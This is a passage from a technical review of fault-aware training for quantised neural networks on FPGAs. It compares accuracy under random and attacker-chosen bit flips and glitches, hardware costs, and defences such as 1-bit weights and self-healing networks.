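Fault-aware training could reverse the advantage of narrower formats. When Noto replaced half the values in the first layer of MobileNetV1, a compact classifier, training with faults raised the 8-bit version's accuracy from 11.6% to 82.0% but lowered the 2-bit version's from 42.9% to 37.1%. Noto suggests that a wider format gives the network more room to spread information across its values.

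### Tests on FPGAs

Noto then used FINN to build 2-bit versions of CNV and MobileNetV1 on a ZCU102 FPGA board. Extra circuits after each layer emulated faults by flipping either the high or the low bit of some values. With high-bit flips in 3% of the values, training with faults raised CNV's accuracy from 19.1% to 80.6% and MobileNetV1's from 21.3% to 56.7%.

The results on the board were within one percentage point of the software results, which shows that the FPGA ran the networks correctly and that the software imitated the added circuits well. Noto didn't test real glitches or flips in configuration memory, control logic or stored weights, so the results don't show how the networks would perform under those faults.

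There is some evidence that training also helps against physical faults. When Vidmar and colleagues put the space version of the DPU in a proton beam, fault-aware training reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.6% to 2.2%. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also cite a radiation test in which this kind of training made quantised networks on an FPGA more resilient.

Noto writes that Zahid and colleagues, who introduced the method, achieved robustness comparable to TMR with much less hardware. They trained the network to tolerate whole channels or pixels stuck at one value. TMR can correct any fault confined to one copy, including kinds that nobody thought of during training.

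### A network that repairs itself

The self-healing network by Ma and Bloom combines fault-aware training with a repair program that looks for weights and intermediate values that break a learned pattern. The training sets blocks of inputs or weights to zero, or reverses the signs of some weights, rather than using real bit flips. Training the network on realistic bursts of flips instead changed its overall performance under faults by only about 3%, so the exact form of the random faults seems to matter little in this case.

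The repair program works only if training has made the network's values follow that pattern. Without the part of the training that shapes the weights, faults caused more extra error than in an unprotected network. In a fully trained network, switching the program on reduced the extra error by 23% on average. Compared with a network that had only ordinary fault-aware training, the complete method reduced the extra error by 14% on average, but made no difference on one of the six tasks.

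The self-healing network's advantage over a standard error-correcting code depends on how often a particle strike flips several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third of strikes do this. When they lowered the share to 10%, the standard code kept the error within 5% of normal for longer than the network did.

All of these tests flipped stored weights and biases in software. Nobody has yet shown the method working on an FPGA or under a particle beam.

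### What it costs

Fault-aware training adds no hardware to the finished accelerator. Noto's fault-trained CNV used 32% more look-up tables than the ordinary one, but only because it included the circuits that inject faults for the test.

| Change | Effect on a fault-free network | Training | Hardware in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit instead of 32-bit weights (Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues) | Overlap with the correct regions falls from 94.7% to 94.4% | None, since conversion follows training | A quarter of the memory |
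| Pruning 99% of the weights (Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues) | Overlap falls from 94.7% to 94.5% | Repeated pruning, then more training | 1% of the memory and 25% of the operations |
| 2-bit instead of 8-bit numbers in ResNet20 (Noto) | Accuracy falls from 91.1% to 86.3% | Training in the 2-bit format | A quarter of the memory for weights |
| Fault-aware training at 5% in 4-bit ResNet20 (Noto) | Accuracy falls from 90.5% to 89.7% | Extra passes on an already trained network | No addition |
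| Self-healing network (Ma and Bloom) | Typical error rises by 0.3%, or 11.8% in the worst task | From scratch, with four runs per batch instead of one | About 2.5 times the arithmetic |

The last figure is a calculation for one input at a time, assuming the program repairs the stored weights once every 256 runs. Repairing them on every run would take about 130 times the normal arithmetic, which would remove much of the reason for using a fast accelerator.

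The loss of accuracy can be larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet20 scored 63.8% with 8-bit numbers and 55.6% with 2-bit numbers. For MobileNetV1 with 4-bit numbers on the same task, Noto reports 73.3% after ordinary training. After training with 5% faults, one of Noto's tables lists 71.8% and another lists 68.4%, so the loss was either 1.5 or 4.9 percentage points.

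Training with faults can also fail. The deeper ResNet56 scored 66.5% on CIFAR-100 after ordinary 8-bit training but only 10.6% after training with 5% faults, even though the test contained no faults. A designer therefore has to check the network's accuracy without faults before using it.

### Faults that an attacker chooses

Training with random faults should make a network rely less on individual values, which might also force an attacker to flip more bits. Neither Noto nor Ma and Bloom tested this with a search for the most harmful bits.

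He and colleagues studied defences against such searches in 2020, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues summarise the results. Training the network on deliberately harmful weight changes did not help, and neither did pruning. Larger networks, 1-bit weights and dropout all helped. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so it resembles a simple form of fault-aware training. This offers some hope that training with random faults can help against chosen ones, but the evidence is indirect.

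Training on harmful changes may fail because an attacker can choose from many other harmful combinations of changes. Protecting the most damaging bits did little in Yao and colleagues' tests for the same reason.

1-bit weights help because a single flip changes the neuron's total by less. Each weight is either +1 or −1, so flipping it changes the total by twice the input. In the 8-bit example, flipping the top bit of +5 changed the total by 128 times the input. An attacker can still look for the most important weights, but can't change any of them by as much with one flip.

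This protection covers only the weights. A network with 1-bit weights may still have multi-bit biases or scaling factors, and an attacker who knows about the defence would probably target those. The attacker can also target the circuit, such as the address register in the 1-bit network that Souvatzoglou and colleagues tested. A fair test of 1-bit weights would let the attacker search the whole accelerator again, much as Gao and colleagues repeated their search after protecting part of a robot's network.

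Glitches are closer to the faults in Noto's training, since both corrupt intermediate values. But an attacker can concentrate glitches on a weak layer. In the 2-bit MobileNetV1, replacing 10% of the values in the second-to-last layer left the fault-trained network with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 25.4% after ordinary training. Replacing 25% reduced the fault-trained network's accuracy to 22.2%. A glitch can also corrupt a whole group of class scores at once, as in Ordoñez and Yang's attack on the DPU, whereas the training faults were independent.

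Neither a different number format nor fault-aware training would stop the attack in *Precision Strike*, which spoils only the final comparison between correct scores.
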